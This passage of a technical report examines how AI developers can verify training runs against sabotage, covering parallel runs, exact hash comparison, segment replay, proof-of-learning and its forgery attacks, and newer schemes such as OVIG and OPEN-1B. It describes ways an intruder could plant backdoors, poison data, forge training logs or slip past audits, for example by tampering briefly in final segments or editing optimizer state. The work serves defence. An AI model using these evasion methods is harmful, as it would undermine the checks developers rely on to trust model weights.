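Denain and Wu's full ranges, 15–35% of peak speed and $1.50–3.00 an hour, give a cost of $600 million to $2.8 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is lower partly because it counts electricity and hardware wear instead of rental prices. Newer runs may cost much more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, so a run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $3.3 billion if it followed the trend.

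These sums are large, but the biggest companies could plausibly afford them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most research computing goes to experiments and unreleased models rather than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, so duplicating all of them would have added about 10% to that budget. SolarWinds' chief executive estimated that changes to its software development and related systems raised the company's expenses by 10–15% (Vanian, 2021, *SolarWinds tries to rebuild its reputation a year after its huge hack*).

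Chips and time may be scarcer than money. A developer that splits its cluster between two runs roughly doubles the training time. One that uses a second cluster of the same size gives up chips that could train its next model or serve customers. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, while that of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold. A new gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

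The delay need not be long for an older model. At the same 30% of peak speed, the largest known data centre could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 13 days. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so waiting two years would cut the cost by more than half. But newer chips round differently, so the results would probably no longer match exactly, and customers would have used the unchecked model during those two years.

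### Comparing runs that do not match exactly

If training is deterministic, the developer can compare the two runs' hashes, and any mismatch needs an explanation. For now, an exact match at large scale requires the same type of chip, the same software and the same cluster layout. This conflicts with the need for separation, because the more the two clusters have in common, the more likely it is that one compromised driver or library affects both.

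Without determinism, the weights will differ for innocent reasons such as the order of additions. The developer can then compare only broader properties of the two models:

- **Loss curves.** These can expose crude sabotage, such as reversed updates. A small backdoor barely changes them. Suppose an intruder poisons one token in 600,000 on one cluster, and the model's loss on each of those tokens rises by 10, which is a huge increase. The average loss rises by only 0.00002. In the earlier comparison of AMD and NVIDIA chips, honest runs typically differed by 0.75%, or 0.015 on a loss of 2. Runs on identical chips would probably stay closer together, but the backdoor's effect would still be easy to miss.
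- **Benchmark scores.** These may not differ at all, as with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored image classifier, which was as accurate as the clean one.
- **Behaviour.** The developer can ask both models the same questions and study the answers that differ. Two honest models will disagree often, and a backdoored one will behave normally unless a question happens to contain the trigger.

The second model could still help an investigation. If someone later finds a suspicious phrase, the developer can try it on both models. A phrase that sets off harmful behaviour in only one of them suggests that somebody tampered with that model's training run. Investigators of DeepSeek R1 had no second model to compare it with. But a billion dollars is a lot to spend on a control model that is useful only after someone has found a likely trigger.

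### Which steps can a developer compare exactly?

The proposal from Cesarano and Monperrus, to repeat whatever can be repeated and rely on signed records only for the rest, would divide the pipeline roughly as follows:

| Step | Can it give the same bits twice? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting web pages and human ratings | No; pages change, and people answer differently | Hash the material on arrival |
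| Building container images | Yes, with fixed package versions and no dates in the files | Exact comparison |
| Filtering data and removing duplicates | Yes, with fixed rules, document order and random seeds | Exact comparison |
| Tokenization | Yes; it produces whole numbers, so rounding is not a problem | Exact comparison |
| Pretraining | Only with deterministic software on a fixed setup, and at great cost | Signed records, tests of the model, replay of selected segments |
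| Fine-tuning | Yes, with deterministic software on a fixed setup | Exact comparison if affordable |
| Reinforcement learning | Often not, because batches can depend on timing | Signed records and saved batches |
| Merging models | Yes; each new weight needs only a short sum | Exact comparison |
| Format conversion | Yes, if the converter's version and settings are fixed | Exact comparison |
| Quantization | Yes, with the same rounding settings | Exact comparison |

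Some of these steps need preparation to give repeatable results. A filter that uses a language model to judge documents must run that model deterministically, or a borderline document may pass once and fail the next time. When several machines tokenize a dataset together, they must write their results in a fixed order.

The developer could let each step begin only when two environments have produced the same hash for its input. Pretraining would then start from a container image and a tokenized dataset that one compromised machine could not have altered unnoticed. SolarWinds lets developers control what they build but not how the company validates it, and that rule would suit this arrangement. At an AI company, researchers could write the filtering and conversion scripts, while a different team ran the second environment and the comparison.

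SolarWinds' solution for Windows installers also works for model files. If a converter writes the date into a model file, the file's hash will change every time. The developer can leave the date out of the comparison but should compare everything else, including any template that wraps a user's text.

### Finding a changed shard

Suppose Ana's company quantizes its support model into four shards. It does this once on the system that prepares releases and once on an isolated validation system that other staff control. Both systems start from the same approved checkpoint and use the same converter. The hashes below are invented:

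| Shard | Release system | Validation system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3b90 | 3b90 |
| 2 | e51c | e51c |
| 3 | 08fa | c4d7 |
| 4 | 92ae | 92ae |

The mismatch in shard 3 blocks the release. Ana runs the conversion again on a freshly installed machine and gets c4d7, so the release system probably produced the wrong file.

She then looks at the numbers. One block of the original weights contains 0.12, −0.50, 0.33 and 0.07. The converter scales the block so that its largest value becomes 127 and rounds the rest to whole numbers:

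- validation system: 30, −127, 84, 18
- release system: 30, −127, 12, 18

A difference in rounding settings might have turned 84 into 83 but could not have turned it into 12, and it would probably have affected many blocks in all four shards. A faulty chip could have produced the 12, so Ana repeats the conversion on the release system. If the same wrong numbers come back, she should suspect the software and examine everything installed on that system.

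A signature would not have helped if the release system had signed its own output. Ana did not need to know what the altered weights did or find a trigger. But if an intruder had changed the checkpoint before both systems read it, all four pairs of hashes would have matched.

### Repeating post-training

Fine-tuning is often short enough to repeat in full. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed and price used for Grok 4, that is about 39 GPU-hours, or $80. Checkpoints, failed jobs and deterministic software would raise the cost, but it would still be tiny compared with that of pretraining.

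Repeating fine-tuning also checks a stage that is attractive to attackers, since a backdoor added then has fewer later stages to survive. In Ana's earlier example, fine-tuning took 6 hours and 40 minutes. If a second cluster with the same type of chip and deterministic software repeated the job and got the same hash, 7d1f, an intruder on only one cluster could not have changed the result.

Reinforcement learning is less suitable. The model has to generate large numbers of answers, and Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve a much smaller share of their peak speed while doing this, so each operation costs more than in pretraining. A developer can save money by recording the answers and repeating only the weight updates, but this would not reveal that someone had altered the answers before they were recorded.

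Repeating post-training also cannot clear the pretrained checkpoint. Both runs start from it and may inherit the same backdoor.

### Small shadow runs

In a shadow run, the developer uses the same code and data to train a much smaller model on a separate system. Training cost depends on the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model 1% as large would cost about 1% as much to train on the full dataset. For a run the size of Grok 4, the shadow run would cost about $9 million.

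The small model's weights cannot match the large one's, so a developer could run the same small job on both the main cluster and an isolated one, then compare the hashes. A mismatch would reveal altered loss code or a tampered library on one of them. However, malware can evade this check by ignoring small jobs. SUNSPOT altered only Orion builds, and malware on a training cluster could likewise wait for a job that used thousands of GPUs.

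A shadow run might also help with poisoned data, because small models take less compute to test thoroughly. It would have to use the whole dataset, though. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to install their backdoor, and a random 1% sample would contain only two or three. Even with all 250, the small model might not learn the same behaviour as the large one, and someone would still have to find the trigger.

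### When both runs give the same bad result

Two runs that use the same corrupted input will agree with each other. Parallel runs therefore miss several of the attacks on training:

- **Poisoned data.** Both systems read the same documents and learn the same backdoor.
- **Malicious code that passed review.** Both systems run it as instructed. SLSA makes a similar point about isolated builds, which do not ensure that the source code is well-intentioned.
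- **A compromised library.** Both systems install it from the same source, perhaps as part of a shared base image.

SolarWinds treats a compromised outside component as a different kind of attack from the one it suffered. It takes outside components only from an internal store and checks whether any package's code has changed without a new version number. An AI developer could do the same, but a malicious package with a new version number could still enter the store and reach every environment.

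Using different software in the second environment would help more. Tokenization has an exactly defined result, so two independently written programs should produce the same tokens from the same text and vocabulary. If a compromised library altered the tokens in only one of them, the outputs would not match. Quantization could be checked this way too if both programs followed the same rounding rules. Training would be much harder to check, because frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX normally add numbers in different orders, which can produce slightly different results. Different software would not help against poisoned data, since both programs would process the same bad documents.

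## How can replaying parts of a run check its history?

A developer that cannot afford a second pretraining run can repeat short segments of the first one. To replay a segment, a verifier loads a saved checkpoint, reruns the steps up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the one on record. A match shows that the recorded code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next. Replaying a small random sample of segments will almost certainly expose someone who falsified a large part of the run, but it will usually miss an intruder who altered only one segment.

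### Fixing the record in advance

Replay works only if nobody can rewrite the record after learning which segments the verifier will check. The trainer therefore publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes the record's contents. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff proposed using a hash tree. The trainer hashes every item in the record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. Signing the root fixes everything beneath it. To prove that a segment belongs to a tree of 10,000 segments, the trainer provides that segment's record and about 14 other hashes.

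Berghoff's tree contains:

- the model's design, loss function, optimizer, settings and random seeds
- a hash of every training example
- the step number, weights and any optimizer state at each checkpoint
- a list of the examples used between each checkpoint and the next

A verifier who replays only some segments needs only the data for those segments, so the trainer can keep the rest private. Berghoff assumed that rerunning the recorded steps would give exactly the same weights. Ordinary GPU training did not meet that assumption, because small rounding differences built up from step to step.

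### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a check that allows for such differences. During the run, the trainer:

1. records the starting weights and how it generated them
2. logs the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate
3. saves the weights every k steps
4. encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes the signature

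The verifier then:

1. tests whether the starting weights look random, or asks for a similar proof for the model they came from
2. measures how far the weights moved in each segment
3. picks the few segments with the largest movement in each epoch (one pass through the dataset)
4. checks the hashes of the data for those segments and reruns them from their starting weights
5. rejects the log if any result is further from the recorded weights than a set tolerance

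The tolerance has to lie between two distances that the verifier can measure beforehand:

largest error in an honest replay < tolerance < distance between unrelated models

Here, "unrelated" means that two parties trained the same kind of model on the same data but with different starting weights and batch order.

Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. For ResNet-20, they found the following differences between the original weights and the rerun:

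| What they reran | Largest difference, as a share of the distance between unrelated models |
|---|---|
| Single steps, each from its recorded start | 0.1% |
| The whole run, with ordinary software | 95.5% |
| The whole run, with deterministic settings | 56.9% |

With ordinary software, a complete rerun from the same starting weights ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Replaying short segments avoids this problem because each replay starts from the recorded weights. Saving about one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers did anyway, kept the replay error well below the distance between unrelated models.

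A loose tolerance can let false segments through. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measured each replay's error as a share of the distance the weights had moved during the segment. The tolerance was ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest segments. For an image classifier whose GPU calculations were not exactly repeatable, it ranged from 5% to 84%. One partly forged segment passed because the trainer had really computed 35 of its 50 steps, which reduced the error to 58%, below the 65% tolerance. An intruder's small change could pass in the same way.

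Exact replay removes the need for a tolerance. Jia and colleagues thought a whole run was impossible to reproduce, but deterministic training has since made exact repetition possible on a fixed setup. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit, using the same type of chip and the same software for training and replay.

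### Ownership, effort and compliance

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The real owner could produce the log, while a thief would have to forge one, which they argued would take at least as much work as training. Researchers have since forged logs with less work. Even if forging were that hard, it would not stop a saboteur, who can let the whole run proceed honestly and add a few steps. The paper also describes a use closer to detecting tampering. A model owner who spreads training over untrusted machines could replay some of the machines' work to check that they computed their updates correctly.

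Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted replay for governments that want to check large training runs for compliance with rules, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain data. Under this proposal:

1. Firmware on each AI chip copies the weights in its memory at random moments and records their hash.
2. The company keeps a transcript of each run, containing the data, settings and checkpoints.
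3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that explains each recorded hash.
4. An isolated cluster that both sides trust replays parts of the transcript, so the inspectors never see the company's data.

The opponent Shavit considers is the company itself, which is more like a saboteur than a thief. It knows the true history of the run and may spend more than the original training cost to hide it. The hashes recorded by the chips would make this harder. They would also make it harder for an intruder to swap a stored checkpoint and edit the log to match, because the chips' hashes would be of different weights.

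Large runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. Shavit calculated that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. By the same calculation, a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would require about 24,300 inspections a year.

Jia and colleagues' test of whether starting weights are random can detect a small amount of ordinary training. ResNet-20's weights failed it after about seven steps. But the test would not detect the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in random-looking numbers. Shavit also suggested generating the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known program, which would leave an attacker much less freedom to choose the weights.

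The proposal is a design with several unsolved problems, not a working system. In particular, Shavit knew of no efficient replay method that was provably secure against false transcripts. But Shavit expected that better ways to detect false transcripts could help developers show that nobody had inserted a backdoor.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a run has K segments, someone altered t of them, and the verifier replays q segments chosen at random. If replay always exposes an altered segment, the chance of finding at least one is:

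chance = 1 − C(K − t, q) / C(K, q)

C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered segment. If one of five segments is altered and the verifier replays two, six of the ten possible pairs miss the altered segment, so the verifier has a 40% chance of finding it.

The next table applies the formula to a run with 10,000 segments. The costs are based on the earlier estimate of $940 million for a run the size of Grok 4 and don't include storage and loading.

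| Altered segments | Chance that 100 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance | Cost of those replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 | $890 million |
| 10 | 9.6% | About 2,600 | $240 million |
| 100 | 64% | About 300 | $28 million |
| 1,000 | 99.997% | 29 | $3 million |

Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar formula in experiments on three kinds of small model. A dishonest trainer skipped part of the run and invented the missing records, and the verifier replayed ten segments. When 10% of the run was false, at most 35% of the forgeries should have passed according to the formula. In the experiments, 31–49% passed, depending on the kind of model, though the highest figure was mostly due to unlucky draws of segments. When half of the run was false, no forgeries passed.

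The verifier must choose the segments after the trainer has committed to the record. Otherwise, an intruder could tamper only with segments that nobody will check. Xia and colleagues' design uses a public source of random numbers that neither side controls.

### Lazy trainers and careful intruders

A cloud company that is paid to train a model but skips some of the work has to skip a lot of it to save much money. An intruder may need very little. The next table shows which segments would fail if the verifier replayed them exactly with untampered software:

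| What someone does | Segments that fail |
|---|---|
| Runs altered loss code throughout training | All |
| Skips a tenth of the training | About a tenth |
| Doubles the size of every update on one day of a 100-day run | About 1% |
| Trains the model on a hidden task between two checkpoints | One |
| Replaces a stored checkpoint and its entry in the log before the commitment | One |
| Poisons the dataset before the trainer records its hashes | None |
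| Swaps the final weights after the run | None, but the weights no longer match the last recorded hash |

Later segments can still pass a replay when an earlier one has been altered. Suppose an intruder trains a backdoor into a model during segment 6 of 10. Segments 7 to 10 start from the backdoored weights, and the cluster computes them correctly, so they all pass. Only a replay of segment 6 exposes the change, even though the backdoor may still be in the released model.

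Berghoff recognised this weakness in 2020. In one example, an attacker alters 5 of 2,500 segments and the verifier replays 50, so the verifier has a 90% chance of missing the attack. The attacker can also lie about how many steps a segment contained, so a segment that appears to have the usual number could hide a much longer session with a large amount of poisoned data.

Replay is much better at finding tampering that continues throughout a run than brief tampering. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code worked on every batch, so replaying any one segment with clean code would expose it. Even their lighter version, which acted on a tenth of the batches, would affect about five batches in a segment of 50. To avoid detection, an intruder therefore has to act briefly. If they act early, later training may weaken the backdoor, so the final segments are probably the most attractive targets.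 A developer could replay all the final segments and sample the rest.

### Choosing suspicious segments

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because crude forgeries contain sudden jumps. They tested a forged log that joined the start of one run to the end of another. Its one false update was far larger than any genuine one, so checking the largest update in each of the 200 epochs would find it, while checking 200 random updates would find it only once in 390 attempts.

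A backdoor need not cause such a jump. An attacker can also make honest updates unusually large so that the verifier uses its checks on them, as Jia and colleagues acknowledged. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that an adversary can steer this method towards updates of its choice. Berghoff had already described another way to evade the method, by spreading a large change over neighbouring segments until none of them stands out.

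Xia and colleagues tested a mixed approach. They ranked training steps by how unusual their changes in loss and update sizes were, took about four-fifths of the sample from the top 15%, and drew the rest at random. They tried this on six fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with 200 steps, of which five were altered:

| Alteration | Altered steps in the top 15% | Checks for a 90% chance, mixed approach | Checks for a 90% chance, random |
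|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four | 9 of 15 | 19 in all three runs | 74 |
| Update skipped | 1 of 15 | 92, 33 and 92 | 74 |

The ranking helped the audit catch tampering that left a visible mark, but usually made the audit worse at catching the other kind. It also relied on figures that the trainer reports. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the altered steps with smoother ones, the ranking missed all of those steps and the mixed approach needed 92 checks. Replay can expose false figures, but only in the segments that the verifier picks.

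An audit can also replay many more steps than it checks. In a separate test, Xia and colleagues planted three violations in a 100-step run and randomly chose ten steps to check. The verifier accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the log recorded an update size of zero but the replay produced 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because each check had to start from an earlier checkpoint and some also repeated the steps before it. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

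Tests that need little compute can cover every segment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends them alongside random replay, together with rules that prevent a trainer from combining segments of different runs. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a verifier can detect such combinations by comparing hashes to check that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one and that the last segment ends with the released model.

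When choosing which segments to replay, a developer could also favor those that follow a restart, a manual change to the settings or an unusual login. The records of these events would have to come from a system that the intruder did not control.

### The cost of storing checkpoints

Replay requires full checkpoints, which hold three numbers per parameter when training uses Adam. At four bytes per number, each checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters would take 12 terabytes, and 10,000 checkpoints would take 120,000 terabytes. In 2020, Berghoff allowed only about 2 gigabytes per checkpoint for a large network, including the optimizer data and the hash tree.

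The trainer can cut storage to 1,200 terabytes by keeping 100 checkpoints instead of 10,000, but each segment is then 100 times as long. Replaying one long segment takes as much compute as replaying 100 short ones and gives the same 1% chance of finding a single altered segment. However, the verifier gets one long sample instead of 100 short ones spread over the run, and if training is nondeterministic, the replay error of an honest run has more time to grow within each segment.

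If training is deterministic, a verifier can narrow a mismatch down to one step even when the weights from most steps weren't saved. Xia and colleagues recorded a hash of the full training state after every step but saved a full checkpoint only every fifth step. A verifier can start from the nearest saved checkpoint, recompute the missing states and compare their hashes with the record.

In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the trainer commits to one epoch's checkpoints at a time, learns which segments the verifier will check, and deletes the others. They estimate that this would cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier has promised exactly ten checks, a trainer who has seen the tenth knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer can't predict later choices from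 earlier ones.

Before deleting the checkpoints, a developer could save just their weights to search for backdoors later. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up a sixth of the space of the full checkpoints.

### Replaying with clean software

Suppose an intruder has altered the loss code in the container image on Ana's training cluster. If Ben replays a segment using the same image, he computes the same altered loss and gets exactly the recorded weights. To expose the change, he has to build the training program from reviewed source code on machines that the intruder cannot reach.

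Ben also has to choose how much his software should differ from Ana's. If he compiles the same reviewed source code separately, he can detect malware that was only on Ana's cluster, but not a backdoor in the published source code of a library they both use. A different framework could expose that backdoor, but Ben would have to accept small numerical differences, and he might mistake the effect of subtle tampering for one of them.

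CertiSum's exact sums might eventually remove this trade-off for hardware and its software. If the method works at the scale of a leading model, Ben could replay a segment with another maker's chips and libraries and still expect an exact match.

### Poisoned data in an honest log

Replay checks whether the recorded data produced the recorded weights, not whether the data was safe. As with parallel runs, poisoned documents will pass if Ana's log lists them correctly, because Ben trains on the same documents and gets the same weights. Berghoff warned that poisoned data still needs a separate check, and Xia and colleagues explicitly excluded such poisoning from their audit.

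Nguyen and colleagues' verifier rejected every run with poisoned labels, but only because it had a clean copy of the agreed dataset. The dishonest trainer had used altered labels, so rerunning segments with the correct ones gave different weights. A developer whose only copy is already poisoned could not detect the poisoning this way.

Replay can still make poisoned data easier to find. If an attacker's code creates the poisoned examples only in memory, replaying an affected segment with clean code and the stored dataset will not reproduce the recorded weights. To pass every possible replay, the attacker has to store the poisoned examples in the dataset, where a better scanner may later detect them.

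## Can a training history be forged, and what stops it?

Replay is useful only if a false record is hard to write. In 2022, two groups of researchers described ways to write false logs that pass proof-of-learning with less work than honest training. These methods exploited the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences or relied on knowing which updates the verifier would check. Later schemes make replay exact, set the tolerance more carefully, or lock the record during training. These changes stop the known forgeries, but a brief intrusion can still go undetected unless someone replays the altered steps.

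The forgers in this research have stolen a finished model and want to claim that they trained it. An intruder who swaps a model's weights could use the same methods to forge a training history that appears to lead to the replacement weights.

### How to fake a training log

Zhang and colleagues (not the group that made sums agree across GPU layouts) proposed two main ways to forge a training history, which Fang and colleagues later tried to reproduce. In one, the forger trains a new model honestly for a while, then searches for made-up data that would turn its weights into the stolen ones in a single training step. Neither group got this to work. Fang and colleagues think it is unlikely to succeed because a training image in their tests had 3,072 numbers while one update to the model had about 270,000, so the images can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates.

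The other method avoids almost all real training. The forger picks random starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and records points along the line as checkpoints. The forger then adjusts the training images until training on them hardly moves the weights.

Suppose the line is as long as the distance between two unrelated models, and the verifier's tolerance is 0.8% of that distance. A forger who divides the line into 200 equal parts puts checkpoints 0.5% apart. When the verifier replays a part, the weights stay almost where they started, so they miss the next checkpoint by about 0.5%. The verifier accepts the result, although the recorded data didn't produce the recorded change.

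Zhang and colleagues assumed the forger could choose the segment length, and used 100 steps with a tolerance of 10%. When Fang and colleagues reduced these to 10 steps and 1%, they could no longer find suitable images.

Fang and colleagues then found that writing a learning rate close to zero in the log was an easier way to keep the weights still. The images can then be random. Making each false checkpoint takes about one arithmetic operation per weight, far less computation than a training step. The forged logs passed verification for both image classifiers from the original proof-of-learning tests, even when the verifier checked every update.

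Their other attack targeted a verifier who checks only the five largest updates in each epoch, or pass through the data. The forger computes five real updates with a large learning rate, so that the verifier picks those, and fills in the rest with points on a line. In an epoch of 390 steps, five real steps are about 1.3% of the work. The verifier picked the five real updates every time.

These results carry extra weight because all seven authors of proof-of-learning were among the authors of the attack paper.

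### What nobody has proved

Proof-of-learning relies on three assumptions, and the attacks broke two of them:

- **Honest replays differ only slightly.** They do, but a fixed tolerance that accepts all honest differences can also accept false updates.
- **A few updates can stand for the whole log.** Choosing the largest ones lets the forger decide what the verifier sees.
- **Knowing the final weights does not make a valid history cheaper to produce.** Nobody has broken this assumption or proved it.

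Fang and colleagues proved that a best tolerance exists for each step. If a verifier wants to accept 99% of honest replays, the best tolerance is the smallest one that does so. But to calculate it, the verifier would need to know how rounding differences behave at that step on that hardware and software, and no theory yet describes this.

They suggested a better rule of thumb, which compares the replay error with the size of the update. In the earlier example, the recorded update is 0.5% and the replayed one is nearly zero, so the error is about as large as the recorded update and the verifier rejects it. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones.

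The third assumption depends on another unsolved problem. A large neural network can end up with many different sets of weights that work about equally well, and there may be many ways to train it to each set. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The finished models were on average 71.5 units apart, while their weights were 55.5 units from zero. Honest training is therefore very unlikely to produce another model's weights by chance. A forger who already knows the final weights might still find a shortcut to them, and learning theory can't yet rule that out. Fang and colleagues therefore concluded that a provably secure version of proof-of-learning would have to wait for a better understanding of how training works.

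Exact replay would stop the straight-line forgeries. A near-zero learning rate leaves the weights close to the next checkpoint but not equal to it, so the hashes differ. To pass, the forger would have to find data that produces exactly the recorded weights through real training steps, which is even harder than the search that Zhang and colleagues tried without success.

Developers can also make forgery harder by publishing the hash of each checkpoint when they save it, an approach Fang and colleagues considered promising. An intruder who later swaps the final weights cannot forge a new series of checkpoints leading to them, because the hashes of the earlier checkpoints are already public. The intruder would have to fit the whole change into the steps after the last published hash, and a verifier can replay all of those steps.

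### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which checks a training log by testing the model's checkpoints for traces of the listed data. A model usually predicts a document better just after training on it. If the log lists a document as used between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict it noticeably better than the earlier one. A log that lists documents the model was never trained on should fail this test.

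The method needs no exact replay, but it gives only statistical evidence and is better suited to finding false entries than missing ones. For example, if an intruder trains the model on all the listed documents plus a few hundred poisoned ones, the model will still show the expected memorization of the listed documents. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, add that a trainer could use the right data but change how the program calculates with it. They report that an attacker who knew the rules got past proof-of-training-data in at least one of their tests.

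### Making different machines agree

Srivastava and colleagues addressed the weakness that Fang's group had exposed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). In their method, the trainer also logs rounding choices so that an auditor with another type of GPU gets exactly the same weights.

Suppose both machines must round a result to two decimal places. The trainer's GPU gets 0.12499 and rounds it down to 0.12, while the auditor's gets 0.12501 and would round it up to 0.13. The trainer's log records "down", so the auditor rounds down too, and the tiny difference disappears instead of spreading. The auditor should follow the log only when its own number is this close to the boundary. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could use the log to change the result.

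The trainer also puts the weights from each stage into a hash tree. If the auditor's final hash differs, the two sides compare earlier hashes by binary search, the same method that can find when a backdoor first appeared in old checkpoints. In a run of 80,000 steps, they need about 17 comparisons to find the first step where their hashes differ. The scheme is called optimistic because it treats the trainer's result as correct unless someone disputes it.

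Verde (2025) narrows the search further, to a single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee repeats only that operation to decide who was wrong, so it needs very little computing power. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, wants people to be able to train models on computers rented from strangers, whether data centres or MacBook owners. It also wrote RepOps, a library that produces bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. Without identical results, two honest suppliers would disagree, and the referee would have to settle disputes in which neither had cheated.

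Both designs find a brief change if at least one party doing the training is honest and uses clean software. But a disagreement appears only after two parties have each done the full training run. For a run the size of Grok 4, the second run costs another $940 million, and the efficient search at the end saves almost none of that.

### Setting a better tolerance

OVIG allows for small differences between results from different GPUs. Su and colleagues designed it for a customer who pays an outside company to post-train a model. Before the job starts, the customer or a third party runs part of it on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. These measurements are used to set a limit on how much results can differ in honest training. The company then trains the model and records its commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can edit. A committee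 reruns randomly chosen parts of the training and rejects the work if a difference exceeds the limit.

The limit applies to the whole pattern of differences, because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. Suppose honest replay changes each of 1,000 gradients by 0.01. The overall distance, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.316. If an attacker changes one gradient by 0.3 and the other 999 differ by only 0.001, the distance is 0.302, so a check on the total would accept it. OVIG also checks the largest differences, and 0.3 is thirty times the normal value.

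Su and colleagues tested this check on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, using ten GPUs. They tried skipping part of a batch, using old updates, calculating at lower precision and tampering with the data. In another attack, the attacker knew the limit and pushed the model towards chosen answers as hard as the limit allowed. None of the attacks succeeded. With fixed settings, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches of training.

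OVIG increased computation by 14.3%, not counting the initial measurements. On one language model, keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

The zero success rate does not cover direct attacks on the optimizer state, which Su and colleagues exclude. OVIG checks only for changes that show up in the gradients. In Adam, an intruder could edit the stored averages m and v so that the next updates move the weights in a chosen direction. A committee that starts its replay from the edited averages would reproduce the same updates.

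OVIG also depends on an honest majority of the committee and on a deposit that the company loses if it cheats. The deposit has to make cheating unprofitable so that the committee can leave most of the run unchecked. The deposit may deter a company that wants to save money, but it would not deter a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the company, since the company would be the one to lose the deposit.

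SciCheck also allows small differences, but its trainer has to commit to each epoch's checkpoints before the verifier picks segments from them. Any segment might be picked, so the forger can't prepare five real updates and invent the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues combine these spot checks with a statistical test of the whole run. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with the trainer's. One of these is the effective signal:

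effective signal = (mean gradient)² ÷ average of (gradient²)

An attacker who reverses the signs of a random fraction s of the gradients multiplies their mean by 1 − 2s but leaves their squares unchanged, so the effective signal falls to (1 − 2s)² of its original value. Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and reversing half leaves none. A forger who copies statistics from a genuine run passes this test, so the spot checks have to catch training that never happened.

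Nguyen and colleagues ran 2,700 tests on three kinds of small model, each with at most 500,000 weights, about a two-millionth as many as a trillion-parameter model. SciCheck scored 0.91 to 0.98 on F1, which equals 1 when a test catches every dishonest run and rejects no honest ones. It rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. The spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, so a large developer would probably keep the spot checks and drop the reference run.

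### OPEN-1B, a run that anyone can replay

Gensyn's *OPEN-1B* (September 2026) is the most complete attempt to make a language model's training verifiable. Gensyn trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It released the pretraining data, the training code, a program for auditors, and a checkpoint for every 100 of the run's 80,957 steps. Anyone can repeat a training step on a single computer and compare the result with the published hash. The supported hardware includes ordinary processors, Apple chips and consumer NVIDIA graphics cards.

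All arithmetic in the run goes through RepOps, which fixes the order of every sum and makes every device match the behavior of the least flexible one. For example, Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while other chips normally keep them, so RepOps makes all of them use zero. Random numbers cause a similar problem, because each maker's generator gives a different sequence from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers are the same regardless of which chips do the work or how many share it.

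The data also has a fixed order. The program uses one seed and a list of the data files to create a single sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, before dividing them among the GPUs. If a step uses windows 0 to 11, it uses the same twelve windows whether three GPUs process four each or four GPUs process three each. An auditor with one GPU processes all twelve in turn.

To replay a step, the auditor's computer plays the part of each of the 48 GPUs, one after another:

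1. It loads the weights, optimizer state and position in the data.
2. It computes the gradients that the first GPU computed, then those of the second, and so on.
3. It adds the gradients from the eight GPUs in each machine in a fixed order.
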